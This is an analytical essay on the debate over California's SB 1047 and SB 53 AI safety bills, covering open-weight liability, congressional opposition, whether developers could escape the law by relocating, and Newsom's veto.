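The point about the threshold is sound, and it answers the venture capitalists' claim that start-ups would have to comply. But the four professors did not mention open-weight models, so they left Li's best argument unanswered. Their point about companies leaving is about companies that stop selling in California. A developer could keep selling there and still move its engineers to Texas, although it would gain little if the law still applied to it. The professors gave no evidence for their claim about public confidence. Li also wanted AI policy to build consumer confidence, but thought SB 1047 would fail to do so.

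A week later, Bengio (2024) wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that he had always supported open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He pointed to an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could withdraw the model. He argued that developers of far more advanced open models would have to do more than prohibit illegal activity in their terms of service. In effect, he accepted that the bill would make it harder to publish the most capable models, and thought that it should.

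In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Li's point that developers cannot foresee every use. He wrote that they would not have to, because the bill concerned only specific critical harms and required reasonable safeguards against them, not complete protection.

In early September, a larger group of academics published *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which discusses liability at more length. Its signers included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig, and many said they worked with open-weight models every day. The signers argued that liability would stop a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high. They accepted that the bill might make developers more hesitant to release models, but wrote that this "would not be a bad thing".

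Their argument about liability is too simple. A developer may believe its model is safe and still withhold it, because a court might disagree or a lawsuit would be expensive even if the developer won. Publishing a model also benefits many people who pay the developer nothing, such as students and start-ups. A company that receives a small share of the benefits but might have to pay for all the damage can have good reason to withhold a model that would do far more good than harm. Liability would therefore probably stop some harmless releases as well as dangerous ones, though neither side estimated how many.

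The two camps also disagreed about how liability would affect safety research. The academics who supported the bill expected it to encourage research into better ways to test models. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, predicted in his comment on the veto letter that companies would instead copy one another's safety practices to protect themselves in court, because anyone who tried something new would risk "huge future liability". The bill gave some support to each view. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar developers. A company with a clearly better method would have benefited, but a company with an untested one might have struggled to show that it was better.

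### The AI employees' letter

On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI. The employees wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. They did not predict how the bill would affect innovation or whether companies would leave California. Two and a half weeks earlier, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), people who had joined OpenAI to work on safety had criticised the company's lobbying against the bill.

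The employees' letter is relevant to competitiveness mainly because some of the staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all opposed the bill, called its central requirement "feasible". The letter is weaker evidence about open-weight models. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signers, including 19 from Google DeepMind and 15 from OpenAI, but only three from Meta, the company among them best known for publishing weights. Three people who gave Meta as their employer signed the letter asking for a veto, as did one each from OpenAI and Google. The signers of both letters were a tiny proportion of these companies' staff.

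### Would publishers have been liable?

Li was wrong about the "kill switch". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide by the bill's supporters, explains that the shutdown duty did not cover copies of a published model outside the developer's control. This exception was probably already in the bill when Li wrote, because Bengio cited it on 15 August and *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, omits it from a long list of that month's amendments. The cut-off duty on cloud providers applied only to their very largest customers, so a student or start-up using a downloaded model had little reason to fear that somebody would shut it down.

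Li's argument about liability is stronger. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener presented the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to open-source developers' concerns. Responsibility could pass to the company that fine-tuned a model only if it spent more than that and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so a company could have spent $25 million modifying a model while the original publisher remained responsible for it. As computing got cheaper, the $10 million threshold would have become the higher of the two.

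The table gives the position in the final text.

| What someone does with a published model that the bill covers | Who must take reasonable care over the result |
|---|---|
| Runs an unmodified copy | The publisher |
| Combines it with other software | The publisher |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | The publisher, according to thezvi, but the text is unclear |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | The publisher |
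| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Whoever fine-tunes it |

SB 1047 was unclear about cheap fine-tuning because of an apparent drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, when the Legislature presumably meant the opposite. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy altered for $1,000. But a publisher could not have relied on this exclusion, because it still had to test how modifications might make its model dangerous, and a court could have found that its original model had materially enabled harm caused with the altered copy.

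The $10 million threshold would therefore have protected publishers mainly from the consequences of what other large companies did. Terrorists or criminals could strip a model's safeguards for far less, so the publisher would still have had to take care against the misuse that the critics had in mind. Even expensive fine-tuning would not have relieved the publisher of all responsibility, because its safety protocol had to address the possibility that somebody would use the model to create another dangerous one.

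Publishers had several protections. The duty of reasonable care covered only critical harms, not ordinary fraud or deepfakes. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere was exempt, unless the only other source was another model the bill covered. According to the supporters' guide, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's model.

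The bill left unclear how much care a publisher had to take. One court might have accepted thorough testing before release, including tests of modified versions. Another might have compared the publisher with companies that keep their weights private and can monitor users, and decided that a careful company would not have published at all. A publisher could not have used its licence to shift this liability to users, because the bill voided any contract that did so. A company that wanted to publish a very capable model would have had to guess at the standard until courts had decided some cases. That might have taken years, because a case for damages would have required a catastrophe.

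Supporters replied that the bill changed little here, because developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. If so, Meta had kept publishing its Llama models under a similar duty, which is a good reason to doubt that the bill would have ended open releases. But SB 1047 also added penalties tied to the cost of training and allowed the attorney general to sue before anyone had been harmed. It would have made a lawsuit more likely even if the standard of care stayed the same.

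Li's prediction that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI" was much too strong. The academics who supported the bill wrote that no existing model had used more than 10^26 operations, so universities could have kept every model they were then working with. Developers could also have continued to publish new models below the thresholds. At most, researchers would have lost access to the weights of some of the largest future models. That loss would have mattered more to start-ups hoping to compete with the leading developers and to safety researchers who needed to examine the most capable models directly.

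### Interests on both sides

Li had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely objects that Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill, had invested in World Labs, and that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's op-ed mentioned the company. Readers should have been told this, but the bill would have covered World Labs only if it had spent over $100 million, more than 40 percent of what it had raised, on training one model. Andreessen Horowitz therefore had a much clearer interest in the bill than World Labs did. Newsom later chose Li to help lead the Working Group.

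LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist as well as a professor, and Stoica was a co-founder of Databricks. Several people from Andreessen Horowitz also signed the veto letter.

Bengio supported the bill, and a note under his op-ed discloses that the office of Wiener, the bill's author, had facilitated the piece. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their joint statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists many of the bill's supporters but not the groups' donors. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have an obvious reason to fund such groups. That may explain the campaign's resources, but it is not evidence of how Meta would have responded to liability. Jan Alberts, who signed the veto letter, also alleged that supporters had set up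 companies to profit from the bill, but did not name any.

These interests matter more for claims that readers can't check. The bill's text shows that the shutdown duty did not apply to downloaded copies, so Li's investors are irrelevant to whether she was right about that. Readers had no similar way to check whether Meta would stop publishing Llama. LeCun was better placed than most researchers to know, but he worked for Meta, which wanted the bill to fail.

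## Why did members of Congress oppose a state bill?

In August 2024, nine Democratic members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047. They gave three reasons: researchers did not yet know how to test AI models reliably, Congress was the right body to deal with the risks, and the bill would harm California's economy. Only the economic reason is a competitiveness argument, and in most of their letters and statements they gave it less weight than one of the others.

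### Five interventions in two weeks

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she objected first that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers had no standardized test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, so the bill would base liability on guidance that did not exist. She also complained that the bill addressed hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored the harm AI was already doing, such as misinformation and discrimination.

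The longer of the two paragraphs in Lofgren's economic case is about open-weight models. Like Fei-Fei Li, whose op-ed had appeared the day before, Lofgren expected liability for misuse to stop developers from publishing weights, and she repeated Li's mistake about the "kill switch". She also cited a July report in which a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. The report is evidence about whether restrictions were justified, but not about how developers would respond to liability.

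In her letter, Lofgren saw a "real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California", a prediction that opponents of the bill later quoted. Her only example was Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe, which bears on model releases but not on where companies incorporate. A company can also incorporate elsewhere without moving any staff. Lofgren asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study, and did not argue in the letter that the matter belonged to Congress.

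Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote in a statement on 13 August that the bill would be ineffective, punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" and hurt the state's "spirit of innovation". He did not explain how a law with a $100 million threshold would punish small businesses. Nor did he predict that companies would drop out of California, although Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces his statement under a headline about that. He wanted lawmakers to begin with labels for AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust measures, but did not say whether Congress or the state should pass them.

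Two days later, Lofgren, Khanna and six colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill, although the Assembly had not yet voted on it. The other signers were Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, they admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, and warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". They reused Lofgren's sentence about companies incorporating elsewhere, as a quotation in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) shows, and repeated her points about immature science and neglected harms. They also argued, as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, that developers could not control what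 people did with their products and could hardly certify outcomes without undermining users' rights.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" on 16 August. Much of her statement, which Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces, is about federal work on AI. She described the work of President Biden and a bipartisan House task force, and wrote that the review was coming down to "if and what standards and guardrails" Congress should legislate. The "if" left open whether there would be a federal law at all. On the economy, she relied on others. She wrote that SB 1047 would do more harm than good to California's effort to lead in AI, and referred readers to Li for a better approach.

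Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly. They welcomed the amendments Wiener had made since the letter to Newsom but still thought the bill rested on too little evidence. They now made the federal argument in full, writing that states should sometimes "defer to the federal legislative efforts" and should do so here, because AI had national and international reach and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. They added that the United States led China in AI but could not take that lead for granted.

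The members of Congress argued on economic grounds that the bill would lead developers of highly capable models to stop publishing them and would drive open-source work out of California. They also argued that it would barely hinder terrorists, because people could publish modified models in another state and Californians could download them from there.

The two losses described in these claims cannot both happen in full. If open-source developers moved to Nevada and kept publishing, California would lose jobs, but its start-ups could still download the models. If developers stopped publishing, the start-ups would lose the models, but less open-source work would be left to move.

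Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the few large companies covered by the bill would influence its regulators and entrench themselves. They suggested that legislators find ways for small firms to comply with "the same requirements as large firms". This was an odd remedy, because the bill did not impose those requirements on most small firms. But they supported CalCompute, the whistleblower protections and the new duty to report publicly on safety, and SB 53 later included versions of all three.

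| Intervention | Testing is immature | The matter is federal | California's economy would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren to Wiener, 7 August | Main objection | Not argued | Two paragraphs, one of them on companies incorporating elsewhere or withholding models |
| Khanna's statement, 13 August | Not argued | Not argued | Main objection, with no forecast of departures |
| Eight members to Newsom, 15 August | Argued at length | Federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons | General warning, plus Lofgren's sentence |
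| Pelosi's statement, 16 August | Mentions Lofgren's concerns | Main theme | Brief, and refers to Li |
| Lofgren and Eshoo to Rivas, 19 August | Argued at length | States should defer to Congress | Open-source work may close or move; large companies may entrench themselves |

### How the bill's opponents used the letters

OpenAI wrote to Wiener two weeks after Lofgren did and quoted the economic paragraph of her letter. It mentioned her position on the Science Committee, repeated her description of technology as California's "economic engine", and wrote that she had "rightly pointed out" the risk of companies incorporating elsewhere or withholding models. It added that Pelosi and other members of the delegation had also warned against the bill.

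Lofgren's committee work gave her some authority on testing standards, but not on where companies choose to locate. OpenAI knew far more than she did about what an AI company would do if the bill passed, yet it cited her without disclosing any plans of its own.

Other opponents also cited the members. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised Lofgren within two days, mainly for her point about missing standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* lists her letter and Khanna's statement in its references. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quotes the eight members on privacy. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, presented Pelosi's opposition as a warning about American competitiveness.

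The members' arguments already closely resembled the industry's, as Government Technology noted when it compared the eight members' letter with the views of Meta and venture capitalists. By September, several companies, trade groups and members of Congress had given Newsom the same forecast of departures. No one in this chain of citations added evidence beyond Lofgren's European example, so repetition did not make the forecast more likely to be true.

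There was also a rumour that Pelosi opposed the bill for electoral reasons. Fortune (2024) relayed a Politico report that Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress and might have to run against her daughter Christine. Pelosi said in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". Wiener was running for her seat by February 2026. But eight colleagues had opposed the bill before Pelosi did, and she added little to their arguments, so her motives barely affect the strength of the case against it.

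### The replies from Wiener and Encode Justice

Lofgren had written that she had not expected the bill to move quickly. Wiener replied on 11 August that he had published an outline in September 2023, introduced the bill in February 2024 and since taken it through five committees and a vote of the full Senate. He also rejected the complaint that California was ignoring present harms. The legislature normally deals with such subjects in separate bills, and it was still considering about 30 on AI, including several on deepfakes and election advertising. Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call.

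On testing, Wiener conceded that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not finished its guidance. But he pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft in July, and that the largest developers had already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to test their models. He argued that if legislators waited for settled standards, they would never pass anything.

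Lofgren was right that a draft and some voluntary promises do not show that the tests work. Her objection became somewhat weaker after the August amendments changed the standard to reasonable care, because a developer that had used the best available tests would then have had a good defence if they missed something.

Wiener also denied that the bill would drive companies away. He wrote that critics had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and other rules, and that SB 1047 would apply to anyone who did business in California. Fortune reports that he later called the prediction a "tired argument".

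He also wrote that Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks, except for the law banning TikTok. It had not protected data privacy or net neutrality, so California had stepped in. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to Pelosi and the eight signers of the letter to Newsom. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told them that if they considered state action inappropriate, they should write a federal law aimed at the same risks. Congress could then override California's law.

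This is a good answer to the federal argument. SB 1047 would not have prevented Congress from legislating, and a federal statute could have replaced it at any time. The members' best response would have been that a bad state law might do lasting damage before Congress replaced it, but that response depends on the economic forecast, for which they had little evidence.

Gandhi also corrected the claim that the bill would require developers to follow NIST guidance. He was less convincing on open-weight models, because the protections he cited did not cover cheap modifications by other people. He answered the concern about companies leaving by quoting AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, who said that balanced regulation would "reinforce Silicon Valley's advantage". Saxenian knows the region's history well, but neither her forecast nor Lofgren's had been tested.

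The members did not oppose state technology laws in principle. Lofgren and Eshoo recalled that they had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption. In 2018 Pelosi had campaigned beside Wiener for his state net neutrality bill, saying it would "lead the way in the rest of the country" (Pelosi, 2018, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*). The Trump administration had just repealed the federal rules she supported. In 2024, by contrast, a Democrat was president and a House task force was working on AI. Much of the case for leaving AI safety to the federal government therefore depended on whether it would act.

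### What Congress did after the veto

Lofgren still expected federal action when Newsom vetoed the bill. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration "are both moving on AI governance". She did not mention California's economy.

Congress was making some progress on AI legislation. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (Lofgren, 2024) lists the bills her committee took up on 11 September, eight of them on AI. They included bills on AI education, the workforce and small businesses, as well as an AI Advancement and Reliability Act. But committee approval is an early step towards a law, and most of these bills covered very different subjects from SB 1047.

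After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and the other members, who had praised SB 1047's whistleblower protections, to take the lead on protecting AI whistleblowers under federal law (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

Congress has not since enacted safety duties for frontier developers comparable to those in SB 1047 or the lighter ones in SB 53. California had no frontier safety law until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The members who wanted Newsom to wait for Congress were wrong about how soon it would act, though the members' economic warning may still have been right.

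### Federal pressure on SB 53

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation before passing federal rules to replace it. A House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. More than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to the House leaders and the state's congressional delegation to object, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The moratorium would have made the transparency duties later added to SB 53 unenforceable, though it was not aimed at that bill in particular. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July.

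President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, ten weeks after SB 53 became law. It discouraged states from regulating AI, sought a uniform national policy and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override it. SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

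In Washington in February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard. He called it "absurd" for federal politicians to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. His criticism applies more to the order than to the 2024 letters. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to defer to legislation they said Congress was preparing, whereas the order put pressure on states while no federal safety law was in place.

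The order did not stop California from legislating further. The legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent assessments of AI, and Newsom later signed it. Its author, state senator and former congressman Jerry McNerney, said that California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

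## Could a developer avoid the law by leaving California?

Most forecasts that developers would leave California assumed that leaving would free them from SB 1047. Wiener denied this in his reply to Representative Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the safety duties depended on "doing business in California", so only a company with no business in the state could avoid them. If he was right, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would gain almost nothing unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

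### What the two bills cover

Wiener was right that a developer's location made no difference, but neither bill applies only to developers that do business in California. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) defines a developer as any person or company that trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one on a large enough scale. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. Neither definition mentions where the company is, where it trains or who its customers are. Read literally, both bills cover a Texas developer that has never sold anything in California, which is more than Wiener claimed. SB 53's $500 million revenue test also counts worldwide revenue.

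The table goes through the main duties. The last column assumes that the developer leaves but keeps its Californian customers.

| Duty | Bill | Trigger in the text | Would moving end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability, safety protocol | SB 1047 | Starting to train a covered model | No |
| Risk assessment and ban on unreasonably risky releases | SB 1047 | Using the model or making it available | No |
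| Audits, compliance statements, incident reports | SB 1047 | Developing a covered model | No |
| Customer checks | SB 1047 | Operating a large computing cluster | Perhaps, if the cluster is elsewhere |
| Published safety framework | SB 53 | Being a large frontier developer | No |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No |
| Incident reports | SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | No |
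| Summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 | Assessing those risks | Perhaps, if the use is elsewhere |
| Whistleblower protections | Both | Employing covered staff | Probably, for staff who work elsewhere |

The whistleblower rules are the clearest case of a duty that depends on where a developer's staff work. SB 53 puts these rules in the state's Labor Code and requires developers to tell covered staff about their rights, for example by posting a notice in the workplace or writing to them every year. The bill sets no geographic limit on the rules, but a state's employment law normally protects people who work there. A developer that moved its whole safety team to Texas could probably stop following them, but probably not if it kept even one safety researcher in California.

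SB 1047's customer checks applied to anyone operating a large enough computing cluster, and the bill did not require the cluster to be in California. California would have had a weak claim to regulate a Texas data centre serving a Texas customer. But this limit would have affected where developers rent computing power more than where they have their offices, since a San Francisco company can train its models on machines in another state.

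Under SB 1047, a court could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have made it harder to recover penalties or damages. Putting the model in a Nevada subsidiary might therefore not have protected the parent company.

### How far a state's law can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly restrict such trade even when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case concerns Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale in California of pork from pigs that had too little room to turn around, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would initially bear most of the cost, and two farming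 organisations sued.

The pig farmers lost at the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). They wanted a rule that would strike down almost any state law that in practice controls business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected it, and the opinion noted that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behaviour outside the state. Four justices added that the farmers had at least three choices: follow California's standard for all their pigs, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there.

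A Texas AI developer with Californian customers would have similar choices, but supplying California separately would be less practical. Developers normally serve every state with the same model, and SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, so a developer would have had to train a second model for California or follow the Californian rules for its only one. Under *Ross*, that effect on business outside California would not be enough to make the law unconstitutional.

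After the ruling, courts can still strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Six justices wanted to keep this balancing test, and five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). The farmers still lost because one of the five, Justice Barrett, thought a court could not weigh their costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

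AI developers would probably find this test harder to meet. The farmers estimated that Proposition 12 would raise production costs by 9.2 percent, whereas few of SB 53's costs grow with a developer's sales. A developer would also struggle to show that California was protecting its own companies from outsiders, since many of the leading developers are Californian.

A company with no Californian customers has a much better case. In a footnote, the Supreme Court distinguished Proposition 12 from an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Other parts of the Constitution also require a "significant contact" between the state and the conduct it regulates, according to an article on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. A court would therefore probably limit both AI bills to companies with some link to California, which is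 close to how Wiener described their reach.

The hardest case is a developer whose model reaches Californians through another company, such as a Texas start-up that builds an app on it. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, cites a 2025 federal appeals court ruling that Minnesota could not control what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in sales outside the state. But the AI bills do not set prices, and that court's rulings do not bind courts in California. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a narrower view of the limit on states regulating out-of-state commerce. It upheld a rule that barred holders of Californian gambling licences from certain investments, even in casinos outside the state.

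Andreessen Horowitz predicted in 2024 that developers would build outside California. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, later published on the firm's website, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that state AI laws burden developers far beyond a state's borders and that start-ups have few ways to avoid them. If they are right, a developer could not avoid California's law by moving to Texas. The prediction and the argument are consistent only if courts exempt developers in other states but still enforce the law against Californian ones. *Ross* makes that exemption unlikely for a company that sells in California.

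### The cost of each choice

A worked example shows how much money is at stake. Suppose that a large developer based in San Francisco has $10 billion of annual revenue in the United States, and that:

- California accounts for 14 percent of this revenue, roughly its share of US economic output, or $1.4 billion.
- The developer keeps half of its revenue after paying to serve its customers, so its Californian sales contribute $700 million a year.
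- Compliance costs $20 million a year, including $1 million for duties that follow location.
- Moving 1,000 employees costs $100,000 each, or $10 million a year when spread over ten years.

Only the 14 percent is based on a real statistic. The other figures are illustrative.

| Choice | Californian profit lost | Compliance | Moving | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | $0 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
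| Move, but keep selling in California | $0 | $19 million | $10 million | $29 million |
| Stay, but stop selling in California | $700 million | $20 million | $0 | $720 million |
| Move and stop selling in California | $700 million | $0 | $10 million | $710 million |

Moving by itself saves $1 million a year and costs $10 million. It would pay for itself only if the developer could move each employee for less than $10,000, or if the duties that depend on its location cost ten times as much as assumed. Lower taxes or rents in Texas might justify a move, but that would be true even without either bill.

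A developer that stopped selling in California but stayed in the state would not avoid the law, because it would still be training models and employing people there. It would have to move as well, and leaving both the market and the state would cost over 35 times as much as complying. Even if the developer kept only 10 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would lose $140 million a year in California to save $20 million. A company already based in Texas could stop selling in California without moving, but its sales there would still be worth far more than it saved.

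Leaving California would make financial sense only if the law cost a developer more than its Californian business is worth. With the other assumptions unchanged, complying would have to cost more than $710 million a year, or the developer's US revenue would have to be below about $143 million. SB 53 places its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just above that threshold could drop below it by giving up its Californian sales, but if all its revenue were American, it would lose at least $35 million of profit to save at most $20 million.

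SB 1047 carried a larger risk than the cost of paperwork, because the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release. If a court order stopped a developer from selling its main model anywhere in the country for a year, at a cost of $5 billion in profit, then moving and withdrawing from the California market would be cheaper than staying only if the developer put the chance of such an order above about 14 percent. That is very high for a company that has tested its model and believes it is safe. Leaving would also be cheaper only if the order covered sales in other states, because an order limited to California would cost no more than withdrawing. SB 53 has no release ban, so it does not create this risk.

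A start-up covered by SB 1047 might have had no revenue yet, and so no Californian sales to lose by leaving. If it had 50 employees, it could have moved them for $5 million and avoided $20 million a year in compliance costs, so leaving would have been the cheapest choice.

The advantage would last only until the firm wanted to sell in California. At the same profit margin, sales of $40 million a year in California would earn the firm as much as it saved by avoiding compliance costs. To enter the state, it might have had to train a new model, because it could not go back and take the precautions SB 1047 required before training. An investor who expected the firm to grow would see this as a reason not to move.

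Under SB 53, the same start-up has little reason to leave, because the main duties and penalties apply to it only if a company with enough revenue controls it.

A company that gives away an open-weight model loses no sales by withdrawing from California, but it has no reliable way to withdraw. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that people can easily get around a ban on using an open model in one state. SB 1047 would have required a publisher to take reasonable care if the public could foreseeably use its model. A publisher can easily foresee that Californians will download a model available online, so it would have had this duty even if it moved its offices out of the state.

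The realistic alternative to complying with SB 1047 was to stop publishing open models. Suppose an open model indirectly earns its publisher $50 million a year by attracting researchers and encouraging other companies to build on its technology. If compliance costs $20 million a year, the publisher would stop if it expected liability for other people's misuse to cost more than $30 million a year. The example supports Meta's warning about closed models much better than it supports the forecasts of relocation. SB 53 does not require publishers to take care over modified copies, so it gives them much less reason to stop.

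### Meta's decision in Europe

The best precedent for withdrawal is Meta's. In July 2024, it told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the European Union. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. It was specifically concerned about whether the EU's privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' data, not about the EU's new AI Act.

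Meta carried out its plan that September, when it published Llama 3.2 under terms that withheld the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models. The terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, contained the same exclusion.

Meta's decision shows that a company may withhold a product even from a large market. The EU has about 450 million people, more than ten times as many as California. But Meta gave up little direct revenue, because it did not sell the models, and it kept its advertising business and text-only Llama models in Europe. Its choice was more like the open-weight publisher's than like that of the company with $1.4 billion in Californian sales.

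Meta could also withhold its models from European developers without moving anyone, because its headquarters were in California. If it had withheld them from Californians to avoid SB 1047, it would still have had staff, offices and a large business in the state. A state is also harder to separate from the rest of its country. A company with offices in Los Angeles and Phoenix, for example, would not want an AI product that only its Phoenix staff could use.

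### What Wiener's reply leaves out

Wiener's argument counters Lofgren's prediction that companies would incorporate elsewhere, but OpenAI had also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". People can leave for that reason even if moving doesn't free them from any legal duty.

A founder might take a bill like SB 1047 as a sign of what California will do next. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court noted that state income taxes lead some people and companies to relocate, and that environmental laws often determine where businesses manufacture. A company can avoid many of those laws by moving, so a founder who expects California to pass more of them may have reason to leave, even though SB 1047 would still apply. This might explain why Nous Research said the bill had led it to start moving its offices, although the company might have misunderstood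 who was covered.

The text of a bill offers little evidence for or against this version of the flight argument. California had a reputation for regulation before either bill, so a founder who leaves because of that reputation may not be leaving because of AI safety law. One more bill probably has little effect on a founder who needs to hire experienced AI researchers, many of whom live in the Bay Area.

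Investors may care about liability wherever a company is based. SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to seek damages, including punitive damages, with no maximum. An investor who saw a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $5 billion award would count that as an expected cost of $5 million a year, whether the developer was in Austin or San Francisco, provided that it did business in California.

Wiener presented this equal treatment as a strength of the bill, since it would not put Californian companies at an unfair disadvantage. It also meant that the bill's costs would have fallen on developers across the United States. When a law is hard to escape by moving, the argument that California would lose companies to Texas is weaker, and the law's effect on the whole American industry matters more. Foreign developers that did business in California would have owed the same duties, but the state would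 have struggled to collect penalties from a Chinese company that published its weights online and had no American assets.

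## Did competitiveness decide the SB 1047 veto?

Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said publicly that he did not want California to lose its dominance in AI. He barely mentioned this worry in the veto message, objecting instead that the bill regulated models by size rather than by the risk of their use and that it lacked an empirical basis. No public record shows how he weighed these concerns, but his earlier remarks and the law he signed a year later suggest that competitiveness mattered more than the message implies.

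### The veto message

After briefly describing the bill, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He credited this lead to the state's universities, its workforce and its "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom", and did not mention light regulation. The figure, which comes from a Forbes list, is not evidence of how much harm the bill would have done. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, drew the opposite conclusion from it. They argued in their statement on the veto that because so many leading companies were in California, the veto was a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

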